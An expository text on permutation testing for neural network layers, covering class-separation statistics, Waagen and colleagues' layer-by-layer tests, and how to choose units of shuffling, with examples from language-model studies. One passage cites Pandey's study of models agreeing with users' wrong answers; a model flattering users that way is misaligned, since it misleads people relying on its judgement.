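where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the values currently in each group. The analyst recomputes the whole fraction after every shuffle, including the denominator. With 10 trained and 90 reinitialised networks, this divides the observed difference by about 0.95 and a typical shuffled difference by about 0.45. Both distributions then have a standard deviation of about 1, and in large samples both approach the standard normal distribution. If the two groups really do have the same distribution, the test remains exact at any sample size, because the proof of validity holds for any statistic.

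Studentising the medians in the simulation with 401 values per group reduced the rejection rate from 22% to 5.3%. With 13 values in one group and 21 in the other, it reduced the rate only from 15.2% to 14.6%. The remedy therefore needs reasonably large samples, and an analyst with few networks is better off also making the groups equal in size. Ritzwoller and colleagues found the same benefit for means in real data. They adjusted the log earnings of American men and women to have equal means and drew samples of 100 people. The ordinary permutation test rejected too often, and even more often when they shrank the variance of the women's earnings. The studentised test's rejection rate stayed close to the chosen level in both settings. *Permutation Tests at Nonparametric Rates* (2021) extends the method to quantities that are harder to estimate than a mean, and shows that it keeps the large-sample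 power of the corresponding conventional test.

Studentising corrects the variance, but the statistic must still measure what the analyst intends. Majhi first ran 12,375 paired tests between stages of training, using a measure of class overlap in the same units as the activations, and 5,633 changes were significant. In the first pass through the training data, every significant change was in the wrong direction, because the activations were growing and the measure grew with them. After Majhi divided the measure by the overall scale of the representations, 2,707 changes were significant, and the early ones showed the classes separating.

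## Tests of class separation through a small image network

Waagen and colleagues wanted to find the layers at which a network separates the classes, and to check that each apparent increase in separation is larger than chance would produce. They needed a measure of separation that could be compared between a layer with thousands of neurons and a layer with ten. They took one from a branch of statistics based on linking neighbouring data points into a tree.

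### From a tree of images to one number

For two classes of images, say cats and dogs, each image's representation is a point with one coordinate per neuron. A minimal spanning tree connects all the points from both classes using links with the smallest possible total length. One way to build the tree is to go through all pairs of points from nearest to farthest and link each pair unless earlier links already connect them. A tree on N points always has N − 1 links, and S is the number of those links that join a cat to a dog.

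If the two classes are separated, most links join images of the same class and S is small. Friedman and Rafsky (1979) introduced this count in *Multivariate Generalizations of the Wald-Wolfowitz and Smirnov Two-Sample Tests*. The older Wald-Wolfowitz test sorts two samples of single numbers together and counts how often the label changes along the sorted list. Points with many coordinates can't be sorted this way, so Friedman and Rafsky's test uses the tree instead.

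For classes of n and m images, the HP statistic is

H = 1 − S(n + m) / (2nm).

With five images in each class, the tree has nine links and the formula reduces to H = 1 − S/5. If one link crosses between the classes, H is 0.8, the highest possible value for ten images, because a tree that connects them all must have at least one such link. If five links cross, H is 0, the expected value when the classes are completely mixed. Each link then has a 5/9 chance of crossing, because five of the nine images that could be joined to any given image belong to the other class, so on average 9 × 5/9 = 5 links cross. If six links cross, H is −0.2. Small negative values are common when classes are mixed, since S is above its average about as often as below it.

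An analyst can test one pair of classes at one layer by shuffling the labels over the fixed tree. If the tree is a simple chain, only 2 of the 252 ways to label five of the ten images "cat" and the other five "dog" produce a single crossing link, so S = 1 has a p-value of 0.008. Waagen and colleagues instead compute H for many pairs of classes at each layer, then shuffle the H values between layers without recomputing them.

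As the number of images grows, H approaches a fixed property of the two classes. Let f and g be their probability densities, which describe how likely each class is to produce a point at each position. Henze and Penrose (1999), in *On the Multivariate Runs Test*, proved which share of the links crosses in the limit. Berisha, Wisler and colleagues (2014), in *Empirically Estimable Classification Bounds Based on a Nonparametric Divergence Measure*, used a rescaled version that equals 0 for identical classes whatever their sizes. When the classes are equally large, H approaches

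1 − 2 ∫ f(x)g(x) / (f(x) + g(x)) dx,

which is 0 if f and g are the same and 1 if they never overlap. Berisha and colleagues also show that the error rate of the best possible classifier then lies between (1 − √H)/2 and (1 − H)/2. A limiting H of 0.8, for instance, implies an error between 5% and 10%.

H measured on real samples can be far from this limit. In raw pixels, with 1,000 images per class, the lowest H values in CIFAR10 are about 0.05, and cats and dogs are among the hardest pairs. If 0.05 were the limiting value, no classifier could get its error below 39%, but people and networks both do much better than that on cats and dogs. The limiting value also cannot rise from one layer to the next on new images, because a layer computes a fixed function of its input and cannot add information about the class. The measured H does rise, so it describes how the images are arranged (whether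 an image's near neighbours belong to its own class) rather than how much information there is about the class.

### Comparing layers of different width

The tree depends only on the order of the distances between points, so multiplying every activation by ten or rotating the whole space leaves H unchanged. The number of links depends on the number of images, not the number of neurons, so an H of 0 or 1 has the same meaning at every layer. The chance variation is also nearly the same across layers, because for two mixed classes of equal size, the theorem of Henze and Penrose gives S a variance of about (n + m)/4 in any number of dimensions. With 1,000 images per class, the standard deviation is about 22 links for S and 0.022 for H.

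The test is not equally sensitive at every layer, however. In *A new graph-based two-sample test for multivariate and object data*, Chen and Friedman (2013) drew 1,000 points from each of two normal distributions in 100 dimensions. When only the means differed, the crossing count usually detected the difference. When they also made one distribution 10% more spread out, it usually missed the difference. In a typical run, 979 links crossed, against 1,000 expected by chance, which gives an H of only 0.02. The tighter class had 991 internal links and the looser one had 29, although about 500 would be expected in each by chance.

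Chen (2026), in *Cursive*, explains that in many dimensions the looser class forms a shell around the tighter one, and its points lie so far from one another that their nearest neighbours are in the tighter class. The surplus of links within one class and the shortage within the other then almost cancel in S. A larger sample would not help in practice, because filling the shell takes around 10 billion points in 30 dimensions. Chen and Friedman instead keep the two within-class counts separate and measure how far the pair departs from its expected value. Waagen and colleagues used the simple count, so their test could show no separation in a wide layer where the classes differed mainly in spread.

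H also depends on the choice of distance, which can alter the tree even when the network and the images stay the same. Waagen and colleagues use Euclidean (straight-line) distance in their main tests. A common alternative is cosine distance, which compares the directions of two activation vectors and ignores their lengths.

Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2019), in *How deep is deep enough?*, offer another measure of separation, the generalized discrimination value (GDV). They rescale each of a layer's D neurons to the same mean and spread, halve the results, and compute

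GDV = (mean distance within classes − mean distance between classes) / √D.

The GDV is 0 for shuffled labels and −1 for what is defined as perfect separation. Dividing by √D makes layers of different width comparable. The GDV averages over all distances, whereas H uses only the links of the tree, so the two can disagree. For example, a class that forms two tight clumps far apart has a large average internal distance and scores poorly on the GDV, but H will be close to 1 as long as neither clump contains images of the other class.

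Schilling and colleagues tracked the GDV across the layers of 15-layer networks without convolutions. On handwritten digits, class separation improved steadily from the first layer. On CIFAR-10, it stayed flat or worsened over about five layers before improving, and networks of 3, 7, 11 and 15 layers all followed the same curve. The GDV could replace H in every test described below.

### The networks and the comparisons

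Waagen and colleagues chose a small network to keep the results easy to interpret. It begins with four convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image (32 filters in each of the first two layers, 64 in each of the last two). A max-pooling layer after the second and another after the fourth keep only the largest activation in each 2 × 2 square of positions. Two dense layers follow, in which every neuron receives all the activations of the layer before. The first has 512 neurons and the second has 10. A softmax function converts the outputs of those 10 neurons into class probabilities. After each convolutional layer and the first dense layer, a ReLU layer sets negative activations to zero. Waagen and colleagues count each operation as a separate layer, which gives 14 layers.

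They trained this network on MNIST (handwritten digits), on CIFAR10, and on CIFAR10 with randomly permuted labels. The tasks differ greatly in difficulty even in raw pixels. H lies between 0.9 and 1.0 for every pair of MNIST digits, with 4 and 9 the closest pair. For CIFAR10, H ranges from about 0.05 to 0.8, with ships and frogs furthest apart. With random labels, H is close to 0 for every pair because each class is a random mixture of all ten real ones.

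For each task they trained five networks from different random starting weights, and in the random-label task each network also had its own permutation of the labels. They used no regularisation (techniques that discourage a network from fitting the peculiarities of its training images). They stopped training on the true labels when accuracy on separate validation images peaked, but trained on the random labels for 200 passes through the data. The tasks therefore differ in length of training as well as in labels, so differences between their results may not be due to the labels alone.

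Ten classes form 45 pairs, so each layer has 45 values of H. Waagen and colleagues computed these on 10,000 training images and again on 10,000 validation images, with 1,000 images per class in each set. At this sample size, H equals 1 − S/1,000, so a change of 0.001 in H corresponds to one crossing link per pair of classes.

They compared the mean H at two layers with an unpaired test on the 90 values, using 50,000 random splits and a significance level of 0.025. The pairs share classes and the same images pass through both layers, so it is doubtful that these values can be shuffled as if they were unrelated. Five kinds of comparison at 14 layers in 15 networks make 1,050 tests, so some results will be significant by chance.

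### Layers with random weights

The first tests compare each layer of the untrained network with the layer before it. They are two-sided because random weights could raise or lower H. In 13 of the 14 layers, none of the 195 tests was significant. The exception was the final dense layer, where H changed significantly in 12 of the 15 networks. In that layer, H fell by 0.18 to 0.23 on CIFAR10 with true labels and by 0.14 to 0.22 on MNIST.

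Waagen and colleagues explain both results with Johnson and Lindenstrauss's 1984 theorem. A random projection of n points into a space of fewer dimensions changes the distances between them by at most a factor of 1 ± ε, if the new space has on the order of log(n)/ε² dimensions. An untrained layer behaves much like a random projection. With enough neurons, it roughly preserves the distances and hence the tree, but reducing 512 numbers to 10 distorts the distances badly. The theorem makes the explanation plausible, though the non-significant results are weak evidence that nothing changed at the other layers.

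With random labels, H fell by 0.017 at the final dense layer in two of the five networks, with p-values of 0.001 or less. These are presumably false positives, because randomly labeled classes have no separation to lose.

### What training changed at each layer

The next tests compare each layer of a trained network with the same layer before training. These comparisons, like those of neighbouring layers after training, use one-sided tests for a rise in H. On CIFAR10 with true labels, training did not significantly raise H in the first three layers. In the next two layers, H rose significantly in some networks, including four of the five at the first max-pooling layer. From the third convolutional layer onwards, every rise was significant except at one ReLU layer in one network. The rise was 0.10 to 0.17 at the third convolutional layer, 0.23 to 0.26 at the first dense layer and 0.61 to 0.72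 at the final dense layer.

The last of these figures overstates how much the final dense layer separates the classes. The rise at any layer has three parts: the rise that training produced in the layer's input, the separation that the trained layer adds, and the separation that the layer removed when its weights were random. At the final dense layer of the first CIFAR10 network, these parts are 0.248, 0.220 and 0.202, which add up to the total rise of 0.669 apart from rounding. Averaged over the five networks, the third part makes up about 30% of the rise at this layer.

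On MNIST that share exceeds 90%. Training raised H at the final dense layer by 0.15 to 0.23, but H at the trained layer is only 0.004 to 0.005 higher than at the layer just before it. The digits were almost completely separate in raw pixels, so the convolutional layers had little to improve. Neither they nor the ReLU layers that follow them raised H significantly. The max-pooling layer after the fourth convolutional layer raised H significantly in two networks, by 0.006.

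On random labels, H did not rise significantly in any layer before the dense layers in four of the five networks. In the fifth, it rose significantly in three of these earlier layers, but by no more than 0.010. H rose by 0.02 to 0.05 in the first dense layer, by 0.23 to 0.25 in its ReLU layer, and by 0.99 to 1.00 in the final dense layer. In one network, the rise in the final dense layer was 1.002. H cannot exceed 0.999 with 1,000 images per class, but the rise could because the untrained value was slightly negative.

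### What each trained layer adds

Comparing neighbouring layers within the trained network isolates each layer's own contribution. The table lists the change in mean H at the last six layers for CIFAR10, averaged over the five networks. Brackets show the number of networks in which the rise was significant.

| Layer | True labels, training images | True labels, validation images | Random labels, training images | Random labels, validation images |
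|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth ReLU | −0.053 (0) | −0.060 (0) | +0.003 (1) | +0.002 (1) |
| Last max-pooling | +0.107 (4) | +0.108 (4) | −0.003 (0) | +0.007 (1) |
| First dense | +0.071 (2) | +0.056 (1) | +0.040 (5) | −0.008 (0) |
| ReLU after first dense | +0.012 (0) | −0.022 (0) | +0.204 (5) | +0.001 (1) |
| Final dense | +0.212 (5) | +0.084 (4) | +0.754 (5) | −0.005 (0) |
| Softmax | +0.017 (1) | −0.011 (0) | 0.000 (0) | +0.006 (2) |

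With true labels, the last max-pooling layer and the final dense layer stand out on both sets of images. On validation images, each produced a significant rise in four of the five networks, by 0.09 to 0.15 at the max-pooling layer and by 0.08 to 0.12 at the final dense layer. The same network was the exception at both layers, with rises of about 0.06 and p-values of 0.050 and 0.043. Waagen and colleagues conclude that these layers improve the separation of images that the network has not seen. The agreement between networks shows that the result does not depend on the starting weights. All five networks processed the same images, so the result could still depend on which images were chosen.

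Part of the gain at the max-pooling layer makes up for a loss just before it. H fell at the fourth ReLU layer in all five networks. In one it fell by 0.12, and that network then had the largest gain from pooling. The net gain across the ReLU and max-pooling layers is about 0.05 on validation images.

The layer-by-layer results also make the early layers seem less useful than they are. On validation images with true labels, none of the first five layers, which make up the first third of the network, had a significant effect in any network. But *Supplement to Paper* (Waagen, Rainey and colleagues, 2019) also compares the raw pixels directly with the output of the first max-pooling layer, five layers later. Over that stretch, H rose by 0.076 to 0.086, a significant increase in all five networks. Several changes that were too small to detect individually had added up to a detectable one.

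### Random labels and memorisation

Random labels have no relation to image content, so the networks could learn them only by memorising each training image's label, which they did. On training images, the dense layers and the ReLU layer between them raised H from about 0 to about 1, and all 15 tests at these layers were significant. On validation images, whose labels were also random but were not used in training, H stayed near 0, and no layer raised it significantly in more than two of the five networks.

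Waagen and colleagues interpret this contrast as evidence that the dense layers are responsible for memorisation. The contrast is strong evidence that the network memorised its labels, and it shows at which layers images with the same label become neighbours. It is less certain whether those layers also store the labels. The final dense layer computes only weighted sums of its inputs, plus a constant for each neuron. If its output separates the classes almost completely, then a probe that also uses weighted sums could already distinguish them using that layer's input, where H was only about 0.24. The jump of 0.75 thus marks a change in how the images are arranged, and earlier layers may already have made the classes mostly distinguishable.

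The convolutional layers could have contributed in a similar way, by making images easier for the later layers to tell apart without bringing images with the same label closer together. H would not measure such a change. One could test this by resetting the convolutional layers to their starting weights, retraining only the dense layers, and checking how well the network still fitted the random labels.

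The validation images with random labels also provide a check on the test itself. Their labels carry no information and the network never trained on them, so there is no real class separation for any layer to improve, and every significant rise is a false positive. At a level of 0.025, about 2 false positives would be expected in the 70 tests, but there were 6, in five different layers. This suggests that the test rejects too often on such data, probably because the 45 values are not independent. The excess casts little doubt on the dense layers' results on training images, which are large and recur in every network, but it is a reason to disregard a p-value of 0.01 that appears in only one network.

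### Gains that do not carry over to new images

The last comparison measures how much of each layer's effect is specific to the training images. For each of the 45 pairs of classes, Waagen and colleagues computed the change a layer produced on training images and the change it produced on validation images. They then used a two-sided test of whether the two sets of changes had the same mean.

For CIFAR10 with true labels, the gain in class separation did not differ significantly between training and validation images in any network at any layer up to and including the last max-pooling layer. The gain from pooling was almost identical on both sets of images. From the first dense layer onwards, the gain was larger on training images, and the difference was significant in 19 of 20 tests. At the final dense layer, the gain on validation images was between 38% and 42% of the gain on training images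 in each of the five networks.

This test can detect much smaller differences than the comparison of neighbouring layers, because it compares changes, which removes most of the variation between pairs of classes, much as a paired test removes the variation between batches. In one network, the ReLU layer after the first dense layer raised H by 0.015 on training images, with a p-value of 0.34. The same layer did not change H on validation images, so the difference between the two changes was also 0.015, but its p-value was below 0.001.

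Even on MNIST, the softmax layer in all five networks raised H by about 0.001 on training images and lowered it by 0.003 to 0.005 on validation images. The difference was significant every time, though it amounts to only four to six of the 1,999 links per pair of classes.

Waagen and colleagues suggest applying regularisation to the layers with the largest gaps. They caution that, with true labels, a gap may come from either overfitting or a difference between the two sets of images. The second explanation is unlikely here because they divided the images between the sets at random.

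With random labels, the gap at the dense layers and the ReLU layer between them was significant in all 15 tests, as expected. Before the dense layers, 14 of the 50 tests were also significant, but the layer favoured the training images in 6 and the validation images in 8. Memorisation should consistently favour the training images, so most of these results are more likely to be due to chance than to be early signs of memorisation.

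### Repeating the tests with cosine distance

Waagen and colleagues repeated every test with cosine distance and report similar trends. With random labels, H again rose from about 0 to about 1 across the dense layers on training images, and no layer raised it consistently on validation images. However, the ReLU layer after the first dense layer now contributed 0.30 to 0.33 instead of about 0.20, and the final dense layer contributed 0.62 to 0.66 instead of 0.75. The share of the separation that appears at a given layer therefore depends partly on the chosen distance.

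For true labels the change of distance matters more. The two layers that stood out on CIFAR10 validation images no longer do:

| Rise in H on validation images, true labels | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| Last max-pooling layer | 0.061 to 0.154, significant in 4 of 5 | 0.017 to 0.031, significant in 0 of 5 |
| Final dense layer | 0.058 to 0.118, significant in 4 of 5 | 0.035 to 0.041, significant in 0 of 5 |
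| Raw pixels to first max-pooling layer | 0.076 to 0.086, significant in 5 of 5 | 0.111 to 0.138, significant in 5 of 5 |
| First to last max-pooling layer | 0.077 to 0.149, significant in 5 of 5 | 0.113 to 0.137, significant in 5 of 5 |

The loss at the fourth ReLU layer also disappears with cosine distance, and H rises there by 0.02 to 0.03. Cosine distance differs from Euclidean distance only in ignoring the magnitude of each activation vector. The fall at the ReLU layer and much of the recovery at the max-pooling layer must therefore come from differences in magnitude, with little change in the pattern of activations.

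The rises over longer stretches of layers are much more consistent. With either distance, the separation of new images improved in all five networks, both from the raw pixels to the first max-pooling layer and from there to the last one. The evidence that the convolutional part of the network learned something general about the classes is thus considerably stronger than the evidence for which of its layers did so. The evidence for the dense part is weaker. H rose significantly on validation images from the ReLU layer after the first dense layer to the softmax output in three of the five networks with Euclidean distance and in none with cosine distance.

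## Choosing what to shuffle when measurements are linked

To compare two layers, Waagen and colleagues shuffled 90 HP values, one for each of 45 pairs of classes at each layer. On random labels, their test gave too many false positives. At one layer of the untrained CIFAR10 networks, it missed a rise that occurred in all five networks. Both faults come from the unit of shuffling, the item that moves as a whole in each shuffle, which here was a single HP value. A permutation test treats its units as separate pieces of evidence, but these values are linked because the pairs of classes overlap and both layers process the same images.

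### Forty-five values from ten classes

Each of the ten classes appears in nine pairs. The cat-dog pair shares cats with eight other pairs and dogs with another eight, so it has a class in common with 16 of the other 44 pairs. If the sampled cat images happen to lie unusually close together at some layer, all nine values that involve cats tend to rise at once.

This makes the mean of the 45 values less certain than it looks. Let s² be the variance of each value and r the correlation between two values that share a class, and assume that values with no class in common are unrelated. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariance of every value with every other value. Here there are 45 variances of s² and 45 × 16 = 720 covariances of rs². Dividing by 45² gives the variance of the mean:

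(45s² + 720rs²) / 45² = (s²/45)(1 + 16r).

If the 45 values were independent, the variance of their mean would be s²/45. A correlation of r = 0.1 makes the variance 2.6 times as large, so the mean is only as precise as the mean of about 17 independent values. At the largest possible r, 0.5, it is only as precise as the mean of five. This happens when each value is just the sum of a contribution from each of its two classes.

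Shuffling the values individually breaks these links, so the shuffled means vary about as much as the means of independent values. Suppose r is 0.1 and the two layers are unrelated. The true standard deviation of the difference between their means is then √2.6, or 1.61, times the one that shuffling produces. A one-sided test at the 0.025 level rejects when the difference exceeds 1.96 shuffled standard deviations, which is only 1.22 true ones. Chance produces a difference that large about 11% of the time. Using more images would not help if r stayed the same, because the true and shuffled variances would shrink by the same factor.

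### Counting false positives on random labels

The six false positives among the 70 tests on validation images with random labels fit this prediction, and the p-values near 1 are further evidence for it. A valid test on such images would give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 1.75 of the 70 should be below 0.025 and another 1.75 above 0.975. In this one-sided test, a p-value above 0.975 means that H fell by an unusually large amount. Seven of the p-values published by Waagen and colleagues are above 0.975, although they did not make this count themselves.

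If the true variance were 2.2 times the variance under shuffling, we would expect roughly 13 of 70 p-values to fall in the two tails. That ratio would correspond to an r of about 0.07 if the layers were unrelated.

This estimate is rough because the 70 tests are not independent. Neighbouring tests share a layer, so if H happens to be low at one layer, it appears to fall there and rise again at the next. In the second network, for example, H fell by 0.016 at the final dense layer and rose by 0.017 at the softmax layer, and both p-values are extreme. Nine of the 13 extreme p-values belong to sequences like this, in which H alternates between rising and falling over two or three successive layers of one network. The expected number of extreme p-values is still 3.5, but a count far from 3.5 is more likely than with independent tests.

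Tied points could also contribute to the extreme p-values. After 200 passes through the training data, many softmax outputs may be so close to 0 or 1 that the computer stores identical values for different images. Several minimal spanning trees are then possible. If the software chooses among them by the order of the images in memory, and the images are sorted by class, the classes can appear separated when they are not. This might explain the two extreme p-values at the softmax layer, but probably not the other 11.

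### When both layers process the same images

The count for the same networks is very different before training. Waagen and colleagues used two-sided tests for the untrained networks, so the two tails together correspond to p-values below 0.05. With random labels, only 2 of the 70 p-values are that low, both at the final dense layer. The lowest of the 65 p-values at the other 13 layers is 0.059, although about three should be below 0.05 by chance.

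The likely reason is that the two layers in each comparison are linked. Let k be the correlation between a class pair's values at the two layers, and suppose that the links between values sharing a class are weaker across layers by the same factor k. The difference between the two means then has a variance of

(2s²/45)(1 + 16r)(1 − k),

while shuffling gives about 2s²/45. Overlapping classes make the true variance larger than the shuffled one, and shared images make it smaller. With r = 0.1, the two effects cancel when k is about 0.62. If k is lower, the test gives too many false positives, and if k is higher, it gives too few. At k = 0.9 a test at the 0.025 level would give a false positive only about 0.006% of the time.

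Before training, k should be close to 1 except at the final dense layer, which badly distorts the distances between images. That would explain why the only two low p-values are there. Training makes other layers rearrange the images too, which lowers k and could explain why more p-values are extreme afterwards.

With the true CIFAR10 labels, k is probably even higher, because some pairs of classes are much easier to separate than others at every layer. In the untrained networks, 55 of the 65 p-values outside the final dense layer are above 0.5, when about half should be if nothing changed. Real changes would push the p-values down, so this excess means shuffling overestimates the chance variation.

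One consequence is a missed rise at the last max-pooling layer before training:

| Network | Rise in mean H | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.049 | 0.113 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.061 |
| 3 | 0.040 | 0.204 |
| 4 | 0.051 | 0.096 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.212 |

None of the five tests is significant, yet the rises are all similar in size, averaging 0.046 with a standard error of about 0.003 across networks. The p-values imply a standard error of about 0.03 within each network.

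Waagen and colleagues do not state whether they paired the values. They describe the tests as "two-sample" tests of means, cite a textbook by Efron and Tibshirani for the method, and define paired differences only for comparing the training images with the validation images. The p-values suggest unpaired shuffling. Shuffling 90 unpaired values gives a standard error of 0.03 if the values have a standard deviation of about 0.145, which is plausible for values that range from about 0.05 to 0.8. A paired test would give the same standard error only if class pairs typically changed by about 0.2, four times the average change, and a max-pooling layer is unlikely to rearrange the classes that much.

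### Shuffling batches of images

Pairing the values by class pair would remove the lasting differences between easy and hard pairs. But the test would still treat the 45 changes as independent, even though anything that affects cats affects nine of them. If changes that share a class have a correlation of 0.1, the paired test also has a false positive rate of about 11%.

A better solution is to divide the images into separate batches and compute one number per batch. The 10,000 validation images would make ten batches, each with 100 images per class. For each batch, the analyst averages the 45 values of H at each layer and subtracts one mean from the other. The paired test then flips the signs of the ten differences. The overlap between class pairs no longer matters, because each sign flip applies to all the values from a batch together.

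Smaller batches make each H value noisier. For two mixed classes, the standard deviation of H rises from 0.022 with 1,000 images per class to 0.071 with 100. Averaging over ten batches brings it back to about 0.022. However, H can depend on the number of images, and may do so differently in different layers, so the result applies to H at the batch size used. The analyst should also use images that the network did not train on, since training may have linked the representations of the training images.

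The choice of unit also determines what a significant result applies to. For the networks of Waagen and colleagues, the main options are:

| Unit of shuffling | Number of units | Smallest one-sided p-value | What the result applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 1,000 validation images | 10 | 1/1,024 = 0.001 | New images in the same network |
| Network | 5 | 1/32 = 0.031 | New training runs, tested on the same images |
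| Pair of classes, with no class used twice | 5 | 1/32 = 0.031 | Other classes, if these ten are typical |

If the network is the unit, even the rise at the max-pooling layer would not be significant at the 0.025 level without a sixth network. Adding more images or classes would not help.

The individual class can be the unit of shuffling when the question is whether the same pairs of classes are hard to separate in two layers. The analyst arranges each layer's 45 values in a table with a row and a column for each class, then correlates the two tables. Shuffling the 45 entries separately would again treat them as independent. *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, a study of sighted and blind people, describes the same problem in tables of dissimilarities between brain responses, where each response affects every dissimilarity that involves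 it. The study therefore shuffles the labels of the tables, which moves each row together with its matching column.

*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* calls this a stimulus-label randomisation test and describes it as valid. With at least 12 participants, though, the toolbox tests across people by default, because the conclusion then applies to the population and not only to those tested. Shuffling the classes cannot test for a rise in mean H, because reordering the rows and columns leaves the mean unchanged.

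### Listeners and texts as units

Yang, He and colleagues used people as units when they compared a language model's layers with brain activity. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026), they analysed brain scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. For each of 12 layers of a multilingual version of BERT, they predicted the activity of 416 brain regions from the layer's representations of the words. A region's brain score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activity in parts of the recording not used for fitting.

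The scanner took an image every two seconds, so each person contributed nearly 3,000 time points. Shuffling individual time points would have been a mistake, because blood flow changes slowly and neighbouring measurements resemble each other. Yang and colleagues instead reduced each person's data to one score per region and layer. For every pair of layers, they then ran a paired test that randomly swapped the two layer labels within each person.

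Most pairs of layers showed no significant difference in most regions. In Mandarin, a small group of regions differed between the middle layers and the last few. The researchers repeated the analysis in English with two models that process text only from left to right. GPT-2 gave similar results, while Mistral showed clearer differences between layers, but only in some regions. Because the unit is a person, these conclusions can extend to other listeners, though less securely to other texts, since everyone heard the same story.

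A study of word types shows what can go wrong with shuffling smaller units. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh measured how much each word contributes to a model's prediction of the next word through a given layer. They moved a ten-word window along eight texts, so that almost every word appeared once in each position. They compared content words, such as nouns and verbs, with function words, such as "the" and "of". In most layers of all four models, function words had more of their importance in the last two positions of the window, while content words had relatively more in the first two.

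To test these differences, Rahimi and colleagues pooled the words from all eight texts, which have nearly 6,000 words between them, and shuffled the word-type labels 1,000 times for each layer. This treats every word as a separate piece of evidence, although the words are linked in several ways:

- Neighbouring words appear in many of the same windows, and the scores in a window always add up to 1.
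- Common function words recur constantly, so a peculiarity of "the" counts again at every occurrence.
- The texts include spoken stories, encyclopedia articles and scientific abstracts, which may differ both in their share of function words and in how the model processes them.

The last problem is probably small here, because the average importance of each position followed almost the same pattern in every text, with correlations above 0.99. Shuffling the labels within each text would remove it, but would still treat neighbouring and repeated words as independent.

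Treating each whole text as the unit is safer. The analyst would compute the difference between content and function words in each text, then flip the signs of the eight differences in every possible combination. That gives 256 patterns and a smallest two-sided p-value of 2/256, or 0.008. If the difference had the same sign in all eight texts, the evidence would be good even without thousands of words as units. Rahimi and colleagues require a significant difference in the same direction in all four models. This guards against a quirk of one model but not against a quirk of the texts, because all four models processed the same ones.

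### Shuffling within groups

Sometimes the units fall into groups that differ for reasons unrelated to the question. A restricted permutation shuffles labels only within groups, which preserves the differences between them. The paired test is the simplest case, where each group is one batch or one person and has two layer labels to swap.

*Permutation inference for the general linear model*, a paper on brain imaging, calls groups of linked measurements exchangeability blocks and describes two ways to use them. Within-block shuffling rearranges the observations inside each block. Whole-block shuffling exchanges entire blocks and keeps the order inside each one. To compare content words with function words, one could shuffle the labels within each text. To compare stories with scientific abstracts, one would have to shuffle whole texts, since all the words in a text have the same label.

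Blocks can also contain smaller blocks, such as several training runs for each of several architectures. *Multi-level block permutation* extends the method to these cases and finds that the extended method controls false positives even when observations depend strongly on one another. It loses some power because fewer rearrangements are available.

The analyst must form the groups without using the labels under test. *Restricted Block Permutation for Two-Sample Testing* (2025) pools the values from both samples and groups those of similar size without using their sample labels. When comparing trained and reinitialised networks, the analyst could group networks by architecture, but not by whether the trained ones scored higher.

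Other restrictions can invalidate a test even when the data are exchangeable. Suppose an analyst lets each word in a text move at most five places, to preserve the slow drift of topic. Two such shuffles in a row could move a word ten places. The original text and the shuffled one therefore have different sets of permitted rearrangements, which breaks the symmetry that a permutation test relies on. *Monte Carlo testing* (2026) gives an example in which a distance limit produces far too many false positives. Its remedy is to build each shuffled copy from two successive shuffles, each limited to half the permitted distance.

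### Attention heads within layers

Pandey used within-layer shuffling in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), a study of attention heads, the components in each layer of a language model that move information between words. Pandey ranked the heads by how strongly their output changed, once when a user stated either a wrong or a correct answer and asked the model to confirm it, and once when the model had to judge whether a statement was true or false. In the smallest Gemma model, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same in both rankings. Unrelated rankings would share about one on average.

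That expectation assumes that the top heads could be anywhere in the network. If the top heads for both tasks all lay in the same half of the layers, about two would match by chance, even if the rankings within each layer were unrelated. Pandey therefore shuffled the head labels only within layers, 10,000 times for each of eight models. All eight p-values were below 0.0001, so the concentration of important heads in certain layers does not explain the overlap.

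The restricted test does not rule out that some heads respond strongly to almost any change in the input. Pandey's comparisons with other tasks address this. Rankings for sentiment and topic, which have nothing to do with truth, overlapped with the original ranking four to seven times as much as expected by chance. For tasks that involve judging correctness, the overlap was 12 to 25 times the chance level. Some of the overlap is therefore general, but the difference between the two kinds of task is better evidence of a specific link than the small p-values are.

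### Language models within families

Restricting the shuffle can also reverse a conclusion. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) studied 21 language models from five families. They asked whether models that represent different languages similarly also transfer better, meaning they perform well in other languages after further training on a task in English only.

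Two of the similarity measures correlated strongly with transfer. Interlingual local overlap (ILO) measures how often the nearest neighbours of a word's representation come from other languages. Average neuron-wise correlation (ANC) measures how similarly each neuron responds to a sentence and its translation. Shuffling the transfer scores across all 21 models 10,000 times gave a p-value of 0.0001 for each correlation.

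Models in the same family share much of their design and training data, so the 21 models are not independent. Holmström and colleagues estimate that the effective sample size for comparisons between families is closer to five. When they repeated the test and shuffled only within families, the p-value for ILO stayed fairly low, but the p-value for ANC rose to 0.405.

| | ILO | ANC |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with transfer, all 21 models | 0.90 | 0.84 |
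| p-value, shuffled across all models | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| p-value, shuffled within families | 0.014 | 0.405 |
| Correlation within BLOOM (5 models) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Correlation within OPT (5 models) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correlation within Qwen3 (5 models) | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Correlation within XGLM (5 models) | −0.10 | −0.70 |

(The fifth family, SmolLM3, has only one model, so there is nothing to shuffle within it.)

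About 40% of the within-family shuffles still produced a correlation of at least 0.84 between ANC and transfer scores. These shuffles leave each family's average transfer score unchanged, and most of the overall correlation comes from differences between those averages. Holmström and colleagues conclude that the link between ANC and transfer depends on differences between families.

That conclusion is less certain because ANC rises with transfer within three of the four families. The p-value of 0.405 is based on the correlation across all 21 models, which within-family shuffling can barely change. The average of the four within-family correlations would be a more sensitive statistic. It is 0.475 for ANC and 0.70 for ILO. Under within-family shuffling, this average has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so the one-sided p-values would be roughly 0.03 and 0.003. The evidence for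 a within-family link with transfer is still stronger for ILO, but there is weak evidence for ANC too.

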